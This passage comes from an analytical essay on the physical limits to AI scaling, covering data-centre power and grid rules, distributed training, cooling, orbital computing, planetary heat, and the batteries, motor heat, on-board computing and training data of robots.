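Norris and colleagues at Duke University calculated in 2025 that American grids could supply another 76 GW of data centres if the centres cut their yearly energy use by 0.25%, at times of peak demand. That equals about 22 hours of full shutdown a year, though a site could instead make partial cuts for longer. The 76 GW would cover about three-quarters of the 100 GW that Ostrovsky expects American AI to need by 2030.

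Varun Sivaram of the Council on Foreign Relations told Mother Jones (2025) that the study proved the country could have 100 GW more data centres "by doing absolutely nothing". This is too optimistic, because the data centres would have to cut their use reliably when asked, and grid operators would have to trust them to do so. Each site also needs spare capacity on its local power lines, however much the country has overall.

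Losing 22 hours a year would reduce the data centre's output by a quarter of a percent, while connecting a year earlier would gain it a whole year of work. The main obstacle appears to be the rules. CSIS's *Power Access for AI* points out that markets already pay power stations to produce less when there is too much electricity, but no framework rewards large customers for using less when there is too little. Regulators also assume that AI sites can't reduce their demand, so they require enough upgrades for everyone to draw full power at once. Ostrovsky adds that the technical problems are significant too, since companies would otherwise already be reducing their demand when supply is short.

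Texas offers power stations a similar deal. A new plant can connect before the operator finishes upgrading the lines if it agrees to switch off when the lines are full. Other American grids allow this too, but 87% of the capacity in the queue nationwide is waiting for a guaranteed connection. This is because most grids pay plants extra for being available at peak times, but only if they have a guaranteed connection.

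### Gas turbines on site

A company can also avoid the grid by generating its own electricity. When xAI's first Memphis data centre opened in 2024, it could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines, which it planned to keep only for backup once the grid connection was ready. Works in Progress reports that 62% of data centres are considering off-grid power, but calls this a temporary solution because grid power is more reliable and usually cheaper.

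Generating power on site from gas also involves a long wait. In early 2025 CSIS reported that turbine manufacturers had orders stretching beyond 2028, so a new order was unlikely to produce electricity before 2030. The IEA used satellites to track gas projects at data centres and found many of them still at an early stage. The power use of AI chips rises and falls quickly and in large steps, which gas plants struggle to follow, so developers need batteries as well. Neighbours may also object to air pollution. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate respiratory diseases, spiked in parts of Memphis after xAI installed its turbines.

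American industry has built gas plants on the necessary scale before. If gas plants are credited with 78% of their capacity, as in PJM, supplying 100 GW dependably from gas alone would require about 128 GW of plants. American companies built more than 220 GW of gas plants from 2001 to 2005. Such a pace is therefore physically possible, but manufacturers would have to expand their factories to repeat it.

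### One training run, many sites

Very large training runs may also need more power than any single place can supply. The largest American power station can generate about 7 GW, and the country's highest-capacity power lines carry 6–7 GW over long distances. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* therefore describes a 10 GW run spread over 23 sites between Illinois, Pennsylvania and Georgia. Each site would be near a gas plant with 300–800 MW of spare capacity, and 4,800 km of optical fibre would connect the sites.

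The sites would use data parallelism, in which each site keeps a complete copy of the network and processes its share of a batch of text. Each site then calculates gradients, which indicate how the parameters should change to reduce the error. The sites exchange and combine their gradients and apply the same update, so every copy stays identical.

The run would train a network of 72 trillion parameters, using 4 trillion for each token, on 2,000 trillion tokens. It would take about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP, or 500 times as much as a 10²⁶ FLOP run. Epoch AI estimates that increasing the batch size beyond 1.1 billion tokens would stop being useful, so the run would need about 1.8 million updates. To finish in 100 days, the sites would have to complete one update every 4.8 seconds.

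Light takes 24 milliseconds to travel through 4,800 km of fibre. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients total about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ bits, which take about 0.2 seconds to send over a link carrying 6 × 10¹⁵ bits per second. These exchanges therefore lengthen the training run by less than 5%, or at most five days. Epoch AI estimates that the network would cost $410 million, less than 1% of the $90 billion needed to build the data centres.

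The most worrying assumption is the batch size. The largest batch that DeepSeek used for its V3 model was 63 million tokens, and Epoch AI extrapolates to a batch 17 times as large. If batches could not exceed 63 million tokens, the sites would have to exchange gradients every 0.27 seconds, and exchanges lasting 0.22 seconds each would lengthen the run from 100 days to about 180. Extra fibre would greatly reduce that delay, and it is cheap compared with the data centres. The scheme could therefore still work with a much smaller batch, though it would cost more.

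Experience with distributed training is limited but encouraging. Google trained Gemini 2.5 across several nearby data centre buildings, and Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model at two sites 1,000 km apart. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large single campuses for as long as they can get them, because a distributed run has more parts that can fail and requires permits in many places.

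Spreading out a run avoids local limits on power, but the country still has to generate the 10 GW. The gas plants in the example have spare capacity because they run mainly at peak times. One in Maryland produces only 2% of what it could over a year. Data centres that used such plants all year would have to buy much more gas and give up the power during peaks. Epoch AI concedes that these plants are unlikely to be available, so the example shows only that distance is no great obstacle.

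### A forecast from 2024

In 2024 Epoch AI studied whether training compute could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030, and predicted that power would be the first constraint. It expected campuses of 1 to 5 GW by then and about 30 GW of AI data centres in the United States. That would be enough for a training run of about 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

Sites of more than 1 GW arrived in 2026, four years before the deadline. The upper end still looks ambitious, since Microsoft's site in Wisconsin will need about 2.7 GW in total once cooling and other overheads are included. The forecast for the whole country was probably much too low. EPRI raised it to more than 50 GW in August 2025, and Ostrovsky's figure of 100 GW followed less than a year later. (Even the starting point is uncertain. EPRI put American AI capacity at 5 GW in August 2025, which is hard to reconcile with 30 GW worldwide a few months later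 if a large share is in the United States.)

Training runs have not grown as fast as the power supply. The largest run with a public compute estimate, xAI's Grok 4 in 2025, used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and Ostrovsky gives around 10²⁶ for recent frontier models. To reach 2 × 10²⁹ by the end of 2030, training compute would have to grow 4.5-fold a year from Grok 4's level. But under the assumptions in Epoch AI's 10 GW example, a single 1 GW site could perform 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP in 100 days, ten times what Grok 4 used.

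Companies therefore seem to have enough power for larger training runs than any they have disclosed. They may be keeping the largest runs secret, or using the power for inference and experiments because these bring in more money or improve models more. Either way, the size of known training runs in 2026 is poor evidence for Dettmers's prediction that scaling will soon become physically infeasible.

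### From the chip to the outdoor air

In older data centres, fans blew cool air over the chips, and air conditioners removed the heat from the room. In a modern AI data centre, liquid flows through a metal plate on each chip and carries the heat out of the rack to a heat exchanger, where it warms a separate stream of water. That water releases the heat outdoors through fans, refrigeration units or evaporation.

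Liquid cooling made today's dense racks practical. The 72 chips in a GB300 rack can give off about 100 kilowatts of heat. Removing that heat with air that warms by 15 °C would take more than five cubic metres of air per second. Water would need a flow of only 1.6 litres per second, because a litre of water absorbs about 3,500 times as much heat as a litre of air for the same temperature rise. Engineers can therefore pack chips close together and connect them with short, fast links.

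Liquid cooling can also save energy. A cold plate removes heat from a chip so well that the liquid can be quite warm and still keep the chip at a safe temperature. If the water leaving the building is warmer than the outdoor air, fans can cool it without refrigeration. In very hot weather, fans may not cool the water enough, and the operator then has to run refrigeration when demand on the grid is highest.

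Epoch AI's figures imply that cooling takes less than a third of a data center's power. They use power usage effectiveness, which is a site's total power divided by its IT power. For peak conditions, Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and 1.4 for most others, so cooling, electrical losses and lighting together take between 17% and 29% of the total. GPUs take about 40%, which means that ordinary processors, networking and other computing equipment use more power than cooling does.

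Water can be scarcer than power in some places. If a 1 GW site got rid of all its heat by evaporation, it would use about 36,000 tonnes of water a day. A site in a dry region can instead cool its water with fans in a closed loop, though this uses more electricity. Cooling therefore affects where companies build and what they pay, but physics doesn't prevent them from cooling a 1 GW or 10 GW site.

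### Computing in orbit

Some companies have considered moving data centres into space, where sunlight is available almost all the time and there is no queue for the grid. Works in Progress mentions that Google is exploring the idea. Cooling works differently there, because a vacuum contains no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can lose heat only by radiating it, at a rate per unit of area of

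P / A = ε σ T⁴

Here σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power), T is the radiator's absolute temperature, and ε is its emissivity, or how well its surface radiates compared with a perfect emitter. With an emissivity of 0.9 and a temperature of 300 kelvin, each side radiates 413 watts per square metre. A 1 GW data centre would need 2.4 square kilometres of radiator if only one side radiated heat, or 1.2 if both did. The real figure would be somewhat larger, because the radiator also absorbs sunlight and heat from the Earth.

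Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration*, also expect radiators of several square kilometres. They treat orbit as a way to keep the heat of computation away from the Earth, but in their second paper they say that radiating heat is too inefficient for orbital computing to help on a meaningful scale.

The satellite's solar panels would be larger than its radiator. Sunlight near the Earth delivers about 1,360 watts per square metre, so panels that convert a fifth of it to electricity would need an area of 3.7 square kilometres to produce 1 GW. Raising the radiator's temperature to 350 kelvin (77 °C) would reduce its one-sided area from 2.4 to 1.3 square kilometres, if the chips can tolerate a coolant that warm.

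Weight is a bigger problem than heat. If the panels and a two-sided radiator weigh 5 kilograms per square metre, together they would weigh about 24,500 tonnes without the chips. At $500 per kilogram, launching them would cost $12 billion, about as much as building a 1 GW data centre on the ground, not counting the computers. The owner would mainly save on electricity, which is a small part of the cost. Putting data centres in orbit makes economic sense only if launches become very cheap or power on the ground becomes very hard to get.

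### Heating the planet

Zhu and Zhu argue that if computing keeps growing exponentially, the Earth's capacity to absorb heat will become AI's main bottleneck in the coming decades. Their first paper uses a maximum rate at which the planet can safely release heat, but gives no value for it. In their second paper, *The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (2026), they predict that the planet will cross a critical threshold in less than 6.5 years.

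They begin with the Earth's energy imbalance, the difference between the energy the planet absorbs from the Sun and the energy it radiates into space. They put this imbalance at 1.36 watts per square metre, or 2.19 × 10²² joules a year over the whole surface. They assume that another 0.3 °C of warming would bring irreversible ecological collapse, and that warming the planet by that much takes 1.42 × 10²³ joules. At that rate, the planet would accumulate this energy in 6.5 years.

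This calculation does not involve AI. The imbalance comes mainly from greenhouse gases, which slow the escape of heat into space, and Zhu and Zhu call AI's waste heat "currently a minor factor". AI's 30 GW, spread over the Earth's surface of 5.1 × 10¹⁴ square metres, comes to 0.00006 watts per square metre, and the imbalance is about 23,000 times as large.

They also describe a scenario in which uncontrolled growth in computing shortens the countdown to four or five years. To shorten it to five, AI would have to release an average of 6.5 × 10²¹ extra joules of heat a year, or 200 terawatts continuously. That is nearly 60 times the world's current electricity generation.

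Their proposed remedy, using AI to make society more efficient and so reduce its waste heat, fails for a similar reason. People use roughly 20 terawatts of energy of all kinds, or 0.04 watts per square metre, so eliminating all of that heat would close only about 3% of the imbalance. Cutting greenhouse gases would do much more, and Zhu and Zhu accept that AI would have to help with those too. AI itself also warms the planet more through emissions than through heat. Ostrovsky reports that data centres produce less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide, but even a fraction of a percent is a far larger share of the problem than the one part in 23,000 that comes from heat.

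Zhu and Zhu are right that heat sets a limit. They point out that solar and wind power mostly redirect energy that would have become heat anyway, but fossil and nuclear power add new heat, and no gain in efficiency can offset exponential growth forever. If AI's power use grew 1.8-fold a year from 30 GW, its heat would reach 1 watt per square metre of the Earth's surface in about 17 years. AI would then use about 140 times as much electricity as the world generates today, so a shortage of power stations would stop that growth long before the heat did.

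## What a robot can carry: batteries, heat and on-board computing

The owner of a data centre can connect another generator, but a walking robot has to carry its power supply. Its running time on one charge is

running time = battery energy ÷ (power for movement + power for computing)

A robot with a 2 kWh battery that uses 400 watts for movement and 100 watts for computing can run for four hours. Doubling the computer's power draw to 200 watts would shorten that by a sixth, to three hours and twenty minutes.

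### The power budgets of current robots

Real robots are close to this example. Figure's *F.03 Battery Development* gives a battery capacity of 2.3 kWh and a runtime of five hours for the company's humanoid, Figure 03. The robot directory Humanoid Hub lists 842 watt-hours and four hours for NEO, a humanoid that 1X sells for home use. Boston Dynamics' *Spot Specifications* gives 564 watt-hours and about 90 minutes for the four-legged robot Spot.

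| Robot | Battery | Running time | Average power | Running time with 100 W more computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Figure 03 | 2,300 Wh | 5 h | 460 W | 4 h 6 min |
| NEO | 842 Wh | 4 h | 210 W | 2 h 43 min |
| Spot | 564 Wh | 1 h 30 min | 376 W | 1 h 11 min |

The running times come from manufacturers' sales material and depend on the work the robot does. Boston Dynamics (2026) says its 90-kilogram humanoid, Atlas, runs for four hours on a charge but only two with heavy lifting, which implies that heavy lifting doubles its average power use.

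NEO carries a Jetson Thor, which Nvidia calls the most powerful computer in its Jetson range for robots. *Introducing NVIDIA Jetson Thor, the Ultimate Platform for Physical AI* (Maheshwari, 2025) gives its power draw as 40 to 130 watts. At 130 watts, the computer would use 62% of NEO's average power and leave only 80 watts for all the joints and sensors, so it presumably runs well below its maximum most of the time. In the Figure 03 robot, the same computer at full power would use 28% of the average power.

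Figure 03's battery could run both the robot and an H100 for about two hours, with the chip adding 700 watts to the robot's usual 460. Getting rid of the heat would be harder. A human-sized body has about 1.8 square metres of surface, and each square metre loses roughly 10 watts to still air for every degree it is warmer than the air. At 460 watts, the surface would settle about 26 °C above the air temperature. With the H100, it would settle 64 °C above, or close to 90 °C on a warm day.

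### Where the energy goes

An electric motor's torque (turning force) is proportional to the current through its windings, but the heat in the windings grows with the square of the current. Doubling the torque therefore quadruples the heat. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion* (2026), Ségas, Opra and colleagues measured this relation on a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kilograms. One of its hip or thigh motors gives off about 49 watts of heat when it holds a torque of 10 newton metres, and 198 watts when it holds 20.

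A motor uses this power even when it isn't turning. A robot standing with bent knees does no mechanical work, so all the power its motors draw becomes heat. Copper also conducts less well when hot, so producing the same torque generates 24% more heat at 85 °C than at 25 °C.

Electronics also use a large share of the power. The Go2 draws 44 watts before any motor exerts torque, about half of it in the motors' own circuits and half in the computer and other boards. Spot's battery lasts three hours with the motors off, twice as long as in normal use, so computers, sensors and other electronics must use about half of Spot's power. That is a much larger share than in the example of 100 watts out of 500.

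A robot's posture can greatly affect how much power it draws. Ségas and colleagues had the Go2 walk at 1 metre per second with 5 kilograms on its back, under two different control programs. It drew 244 watts with the program that made it crouch and 142 watts with the one that kept its legs straighter. The difference of 102 watts is more than twice what all the electronics use.

### Overheating before the battery is empty

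The crouching robot stopped after 19 minutes because one of its 12 motors reached about 86 °C, the temperature at which the Go2 shuts down. By then it had used less than a fifth of its battery. The upright robot walked for 174 minutes and 10 kilometres, until its battery ran out.

Both control programs learned to walk by trial and error in simulation. Learning to avoid heat this way is difficult because a practice attempt lasts seconds, while a motor takes tens of minutes to warm up. An extra 10 watts of heat raises a motor's temperature by half a degree in 20 seconds, but eventually by about twenty degrees. The researchers therefore calculated the temperature each motor would eventually reach if the robot kept walking the same way, and penalised the program for the hottest motors.

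The ninefold improvement partly reflects a poor starting point. With Unitree's own program, an unloaded Go2 walked for about two hours before overheating. In simulation with the 5-kilogram load, a simple penalty on torque squared kept the hottest motor to 80 °C, compared with 72 °C for the new method and 131 °C for the program that crouched. But a second team found overheating on another robot, the Unitree A1. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) extended its walking time with a 3-kilogram load from about 7 minutes to more than 27.

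A closed body makes cooling difficult. The Go2's hip motors sit deep in its torso and lose less than half as much heat to the air as its thigh motors do at the same temperature. Atlas is sealed against dust and water, which rules out blowing outside air over its motors and chips, so their heat has to pass through the casing. Clothing makes cooling even harder. *Olaf* (2025) reports that the small motors in a robot snowman's costumed neck often overheated under the weight of its head.

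Heat limits how fast a humanoid can run. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes racing a Unitree G1 in Beijing in August 2026, where heat limited its speed in every event. At first its motors cut out after about 50 metres and it fell. The team added metal plates to spread the heat, penalised hip torque during training, and made the robot slow down above 120 °C. It then ran 100 metres in 24.3 seconds, reaching 120 °C near the end, and 1,500 metres in 7 minutes 44 seconds, peaking at 119 °C.

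Heat also limits how long a robot can exert force. *RAIPAL* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid arm whose shoulder motors can hold 56 newton metres for 30 minutes but 180 for only 26 seconds. At 180 newton metres the windings produce about ten times as much heat, which builds up in the metal faster than it can escape. Atlas can lift 50 kilograms briefly but only 30 for a sustained period, and heat is the most likely reason. *Learning Agile Perceptive Traversal of Sparse 3D Structures for Humanoids* (2026) describes a humanoid that swings from bars. In the paper's heat model, which the researchers fitted to real failures, a joint eventually overheats if it keeps exerting more than a fifth of the most torque it can produce at a standstill.

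These limits apply to particular designs. Ségas and colleagues mention a humanoid with liquid-cooled leg motors that beat the human half-marathon record in April 2026, though the cooling adds weight, power draw and cost.

### Comparison with the human body

A person uses roughly 300 watts when walking, so a humanoid at 460 watts is not especially wasteful. But people are much better than robots at storing energy and at cooling. A kilogram of body fat holds about 10 kWh, about fifty times as much as a kilogram of robot battery. Muscles turn only about a quarter of that energy into mechanical work, while a good motor might convert 80% of a battery's, but fat still provides more than ten times as much work per kilogram. People cool themselves by sweating, and a litre of sweat that evaporates in an hour removes heat at a rate of about 670 watts.

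Muscle is less impressive at holding heavy loads. Kim and colleagues compared the heat limits of their robot arm with physiologists' measurements of how long people can sustain a given fraction of their maximum force. They found that the arm could hold out longer than a person at nearly all loads. In a test, the 8.9-kilogram arm held 20 kilograms for a minute. Robots do worse than people when they have to work all day without a charger, or in great heat.

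### Why batteries improve slowly

Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, while industrial shifts last eight to twelve, according to the battery maker LG Energy Solution (cited in Hawkins, 2026, *Humanoid Robot Batteries*). Better batteries will close this gap only slowly.

A lithium-ion battery stores energy by moving lithium ions between two electrodes. The energy it stores per kilogram depends on how many ions the electrodes can hold and on the voltage between them. In a typical cell, one electrode needs six carbon atoms for each ion and the other needs a heavier metal oxide. At about 3.7 volts, these materials could store at most about 480 watt-hours per kilogram. The weight of the metal foils, casing and liquid between the electrodes reduces this to 250 to 300 in a good cell. A much higher voltage would break down the liquid. Engineers cannot shrink lithium ions as they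 do transistors, so they need new materials, which must also survive hundreds of charges without catching fire. The first commercial lithium-ion cells, in 1991, stored about 80 watt-hours per kilogram. That figure has since risen by an average of 3% to 4% a year, compared with about 40% a year for the energy efficiency of AI chips.

Figure reports a much larger gain, a 94% increase in energy density over three generations of its robot. Much of this appears to come from a one-time improvement in packaging. The first battery used bulky modules in a backpack, while the latest sits inside the torso and its casing serves as part of the robot's frame.

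Weight alone does not prevent a humanoid from working a full shift. If a battery pack stores 200 watt-hours per kilogram, Figure 03's weighs about 11.5 kilograms. A second pack would add 19% to the weight of a 60-kilogram robot. If power use rose by the same proportion, the robot would run for more than eight hours instead of five. Finding room for the pack is harder. GlobalSpec's *Humanoid robots are tripping over their high energy demands* points out that a human shape has little internal space and has to balance on two legs. The pack must also supply sudden bursts of power to many motors at once. *EV batteries cannot simply power humanoid robots* (Huang, 2026) says that car batteries need significant upgrades for this use, and that robot makers order too few batteries, in too many designs, to spread the cost.

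A bigger body has more room but needs disproportionately more power. Suppose engineers make a robot 20% taller and enlarge every part in proportion. Its weight rises by 73%, and the power it needs to walk at the same speed rises by roughly as much, but its surface area grows by only 44%. The joints must exert about twice the torque, because the limbs are longer as well as heavier. If the engineers kept the old motors, the heat in the windings would more than quadruple. With larger motors, the heat would rise only as fast as the weight, but each square metre of surface would still have to shed 20% more heat. The robot could still run for as long, because its battery would also be 73% heavier.

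### What 100 watts of computing buys

At full power, a Jetson Thor performs about 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per second. (Nvidia advertises twice that, but the higher figure applies only to networks in which many of the parameters are zero.) The lower rate works out to 8 × 10¹² operations per joule, or about 8 × 10¹⁴ operations per second at 100 watts. This efficiency is not far below that of a GB300 in a data centre, which performs 1.1 × 10¹³ operations per joule.

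Thor's weak point is the speed of its memory. It can read 273 gigabytes per second, about a twelfth of an H100's rate, because it uses a kind of memory that saves power. Most networks have to read every parameter at least once for each decision, and a billion 4-bit parameters take up half a gigabyte. Such a network can therefore have at most about 55 billion parameters if it makes ten decisions per second, and about 2.7 billion if it makes 200.

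Thor's arithmetic speed sets a similar limit at the slower rate. Three camera images and an instruction come to about 800 tokens. A 55-billion-parameter network that processed them ten times a second would need 85% of Thor's peak speed, a share that real programs rarely reach.

Most robot foundation models are far smaller, partly because they use some of their parameters many times per decision. In a common design, one part of the network interprets the images and the instruction. A smaller part, called the action expert, starts from random numbers and refines them into a series of movements, typically in ten passes. In *How Fast Can I Run My VLA?*, Jiang, Clemons and colleagues (2026) calculated how fast models of this design could run with 16-bit parameters. They regard ten decisions per second as acceptable.

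| Model size (billion parameters) | Decisions per second on Jetson Thor | On a B100 data-centre GPU |
|---|---|---|
| 2.7 | 19.0 | 314 |
| 9.1 | 3.9 | 74 |
| 16.7 | 2.1 | 40 |
| 81.3 | does not fit | 9.6 |

The smallest model is Physical Intelligence's π0, and the others are hypothetical larger versions of it. With ten passes through the action expert, π0 must fetch about 10.8 gigabytes from memory per decision. Fetching this data takes 40 of the 53 milliseconds that Jiang and colleagues calculate for Thor. They assume ideal software, but on a desktop GPU, a carefully tuned program reached 73–83% of the speed their method predicts.

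### Measured speeds

*VLA-HWBench* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) timed 18 openly available robot models on a Jetson Thor. One call to a model, from camera images to movements, took between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds. Model size explained only 9% of the variation in time. The slowest model, VLA-0, has 3.8 billion parameters and took 53 times as long as GR00T N1.7, which has 3.1 billion. VLA-0 writes out its movements as text, one token at a time, and needed 208 tokens for each call.

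Software improvements, such as merging small GPU programs and storing parameters in 4 bits, cut the time for π0.5, a successor of π0, from 318 to 44 milliseconds, and the time for GR00T N1.7 from 119 to 46. These gains support Fu's view that present chips have a lot of idle capacity, but the fastest software existed for only these two models, and the 4-bit versions produced slightly different movements. After the improvements, memory speed limited the action expert, and ordinary processor work such as preparing the images took 39% of GR00T's time.

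Ten of the 19 configurations that Xu and colleagues tested could keep up with a simulated robot that takes 20 actions per second. This standard is generous because each call to the model produces 5 to 50 actions. A robot that carries out 50 actions before it looks again is using an image up to two and a half seconds old, which may be good enough for moving a cup across an empty table but not for catching one.

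Designers can also keep a robot moving during the delay by computing its next movements while it carries out the current ones. The model in *CT-VAM* (2026) does this on a Jetson Orin NX, a smaller and older computer. Each call takes 201 milliseconds, but the robot still performs almost 20 actions per second. *LiteVLA-H* (2026) describes a drone whose on-board computer produces steering commands 19.7 times a second and written descriptions of its surroundings about six times a second.

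A faster chip would not necessarily save energy. *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking* (2026) estimates that one decision would take at least 340 milliseconds on a 130-watt Thor and at least 108 milliseconds on a 575-watt desktop GPU. At those speeds and power levels, Thor would use 44 joules per decision and the desktop GPU 62. The desktop GPU actually took 225 milliseconds, about twice its minimum. If Thor also took about twice its minimum, each decision would take 0.7 seconds.

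### Computers in self-driving cars

A car has far more energy to spare. Nvidia rates its developer kit for self-driving cars, which uses a chip from the same Thor family, at 350 watts. An electric car that uses 16 kWh per 100 kilometres draws 8 kilowatts at 50 kilometres per hour, so the computer would add about 4% to its power use. Adding 350 watts to Figure 03's load would cut its running time from five hours to less than three.

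The total for all cars could still be large. In 2023, Soumya Sudhakar and colleagues at MIT considered a billion self-driving cars, each with an 840-watt computer and driving for an hour a day. Those computers would use about 307 TWh a year, twice what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. That would be a problem for the electricity supply and the climate, but not much of one for any single car, because the load would be spread over a billion batteries.

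### Planning elsewhere, balancing on board

A robot can make some decisions more slowly than others. Figure's control system, Helix, has a 7-billion-parameter network that interprets the scene and the instruction seven to nine times a second, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *How do humanoid robots actually work?*. A second network, with 80 million parameters, turns the result into motor commands 200 times a second. Both run on the robot. If each parameter took up 8 bits, the two networks together would need to read about 80 gigabytes per second from memory, well within Thor's capacity.

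The planner can also run in a data centre, and the largest models have to, because a trillion 4-bit parameters take up 500 gigabytes, about four times Thor's memory. Jiang and colleagues estimate that a remote chip can respond faster than Thor, even with the network delay. A B100 running π0 could return an answer in 8 milliseconds over the latest Wi-Fi and 28 milliseconds over 5G, compared with 53 milliseconds on Thor itself. Over 4G to a distant data centre, it would take 273 milliseconds.

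A delay of 273 milliseconds hardly matters to a planner that takes several seconds to answer, but it matters a great deal for balance. If a robot's centre of mass is a metre above the ground, its lean can grow by a factor of 2.7 every third of a second as it falls. The lean can more than double in 273 milliseconds, but it grows by less than 2% in the 5 milliseconds between Helix's motor commands. Sending images without waiting for each reply gives the robot more answers per second, but each answer still arrives 273 milliseconds after its image was sent.

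How designers divide the work between the robot and a server also affects speed. Jiang and colleagues considered running the language part of π0 on a server and the action expert on the robot. Before each decision, the robot would have to download the server's intermediate results, which would take 44 milliseconds over the latest Wi-Fi and 258 milliseconds over 5G. In most cases this would be slower than running the whole model on board. If a separate planner instead sends short instructions, such as which object to pick up, the robot doesn't need to download those results.

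These estimates leave out lost connections. Xu and colleagues cite unreliable wireless networks and the privacy of camera images as reasons for on-board computing. After losing its connection, a robot that has received 50 actions in advance can continue for two and a half seconds at 20 actions per second, and then it needs an on-board controller to stop it safely. If many robots depend on one data centre, an outage there could halt them all. A robot that is standing still but holding a load also continues to heat its motors.

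A fast controller also cannot make up for bad instructions. The G1 in Beijing had to run without outside help, so it carried separate computers for finding its lane and for running. In the 400-metre semifinal, it veered across its lane and fell after about five seconds. Lane detection had looked wrong when the team started the system, but the robot recorded no log that could confirm the cause.

### Working hours, independence and intelligence

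A robot in a factory loses little working time to limited battery life. Atlas changes its own battery in three minutes and a battery charges in an hour and a half, so with one spare the robot could work around the clock. Even when heavy lifting drains a battery in two hours, the changes would take only about 2% of its time. Short battery life mainly restricts how far a robot can go from a charger.

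Heat limits physical work more seriously than battery capacity does, because swapping the battery does not cool the motors. Some jobs that need great force for hours will require liquid cooling, larger motors or pauses. These requirements count against general intelligence only on the economic reading of the work claim.

On-board computing does not limit how intelligent the robot's planner can be if the robot has a good connection. Where there isn't one, such as in a mine or on the Moon, the robot depends on the models it carries. It can still stop to work out a plan, so it would decide slowly but might still decide well. Thor's 128 gigabytes of memory could hold a network of nearly 250 billion 4-bit parameters. Fetching all of them for each token takes almost half a second, so the network would produce about two tokens per second. A plan that took 1,000 tokens to work out would need eight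 minutes and 17 watt-hours, less than 1% of Figure 03's battery.

The exception is any skill that needs both a large network and fast reactions. Thor's memory is fast enough for at most 2.7 billion parameters at 200 decisions per second, and running a larger network off the robot would add wireless delays. Helix's fast network could grow about thirtyfold before reaching that limit, but nobody knows how large a network a robot would need to handle laundry or tools as quickly as a person does. If it needs tens of billions of parameters at that speed, on-board memory will limit what robots can do with their hands until engineers build much faster memory that a robot can power and cool.

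## Whether power or data limits what robots learn

A robot with a better battery and faster memory would still have to learn how to handle laundry and tools. Dettmers claims that robots follow scaling laws and that the data they need cost too much. Since late 2025, several companies and laboratories have published results from much larger datasets than before, and these results can be used to check both parts of his claim.

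### Where the training data come from

Most robot foundation models learn by imitation. Developers usually start with a network that already interprets images and text, then train it on recordings that combine camera images, an instruction and the movements that followed. Training adjusts the network's parameters so that the movements it predicts are closer to the demonstrator's. This broad stage is called pretraining. In post-training, developers train the network further on a particular robot and task.

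In teleoperation, a person controls the robot remotely while it records the position of every joint. The recordings fit the robot exactly, but the work takes so much skill and patience that Goldberg (2025) compares it to puppetry in *Good Old Fashioned Engineering Can Close the 100,000 Year “Data Gap”*. Ken Goldberg is a roboticist at Berkeley and a co-founder of Ambi Robotics, which makes package-sorting robots.

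People can also record demonstrations without a robot, either by using a handheld gripper with a camera attached or by wearing a camera on their head and using their own hands. When they use their own hands, software estimates where the hands and fingers are in each image and converts the positions into joint angles for a robot hand.

In a simulator, a program can generate demonstrations without anyone present. Robots can also learn there by trial and error, called reinforcement learning, which makes successful movements more likely. This works on real robots too, but failed attempts can break things, and someone often has to put the objects back.

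An hour of robot data takes an hour to record, except in simulation. In *Neural Scaling Laws in Robotics*, Sartor and Thompson (2024) point out that teleoperation yields less than 24 hours of data per robot per day, however fast computers become. Developers of language models avoided this problem because people had already written the text for other purposes.

### Two studies from 2024

Sartor and Thompson searched 327 papers for experiments that varied the amount of data, the size of the model or the computation. For data, they fitted this curve to each experiment:

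failure rate = (A / D)^α + E

D is the number of demonstrations, A is a constant and E is a floor, as in the scaling laws for language models. The last column of the table shows what the average exponents imply.

| Experiments | Average α | Data needed to halve the failure rate above E |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks (15) | 0.389 | 6 times as much |
| All data experiments (131) | 0.276 | 12 times as much |
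| Unfamiliar tasks (27) | 0.155 | 87 times as much |

General intelligence requires handling unfamiliar tasks, where more data helps least. But the averages are rough. Sartor and Thompson concentrated on exponents between 0 and 1, so they set aside experiments in which more data made the robot perform worse. The typical experiment increased its data only tenfold, and the best success rate in each experiment averaged 67%. Sartor and Thompson found only one paper that varied the amount of computation.

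Researchers led from Tsinghua University ran a more controlled experiment, *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024). They collected over 40,000 demonstrations with handheld grippers and tested the trained robots more than 15,000 times. For each task, such as pouring water or placing a computer mouse on its pad, they recorded up to 120 demonstrations in each of 32 places. They trained separate networks on different numbers of places and demonstrations, and tested them in eight places not used for training.

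The gap between the robots' scores and a perfect score shrank as a power law in the number of places and objects. According to Sartor and Thompson, the exponents ranged from 0.446 to 0.844, so halving the gap took only 2.3 to 4.7 times as many places or objects. Extra demonstrations in the same place soon stopped helping. With 32 places, a different object in each and 50 demonstrations of each object, robots succeeded in about 90% of attempts. Four people could collect that much data for two tasks in an afternoon.

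The last few percent take far more data. For the mouse task, the fitted curve predicts that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 combinations of place and object instead of 32. Each network also learned only one task, so the results show how a robot can pour water in a new kitchen, but not how it could learn to do something else there.

### Hundreds of thousands of hours

In November 2025, Generalist AI's *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* described a model trained on 270,000 hours of recordings of people doing manual work, to which the company was adding 10,000 hours a week. The company pretrained copies of the model on different amounts of data, then trained each copy further on the same 16 sets of tasks. The error in predicting the next movement fell as a power law in the amount of pretraining data, and success rates on real robots also rose. Models with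 a billion parameters stopped improving early, while those with 6 and 7 billion kept improving.

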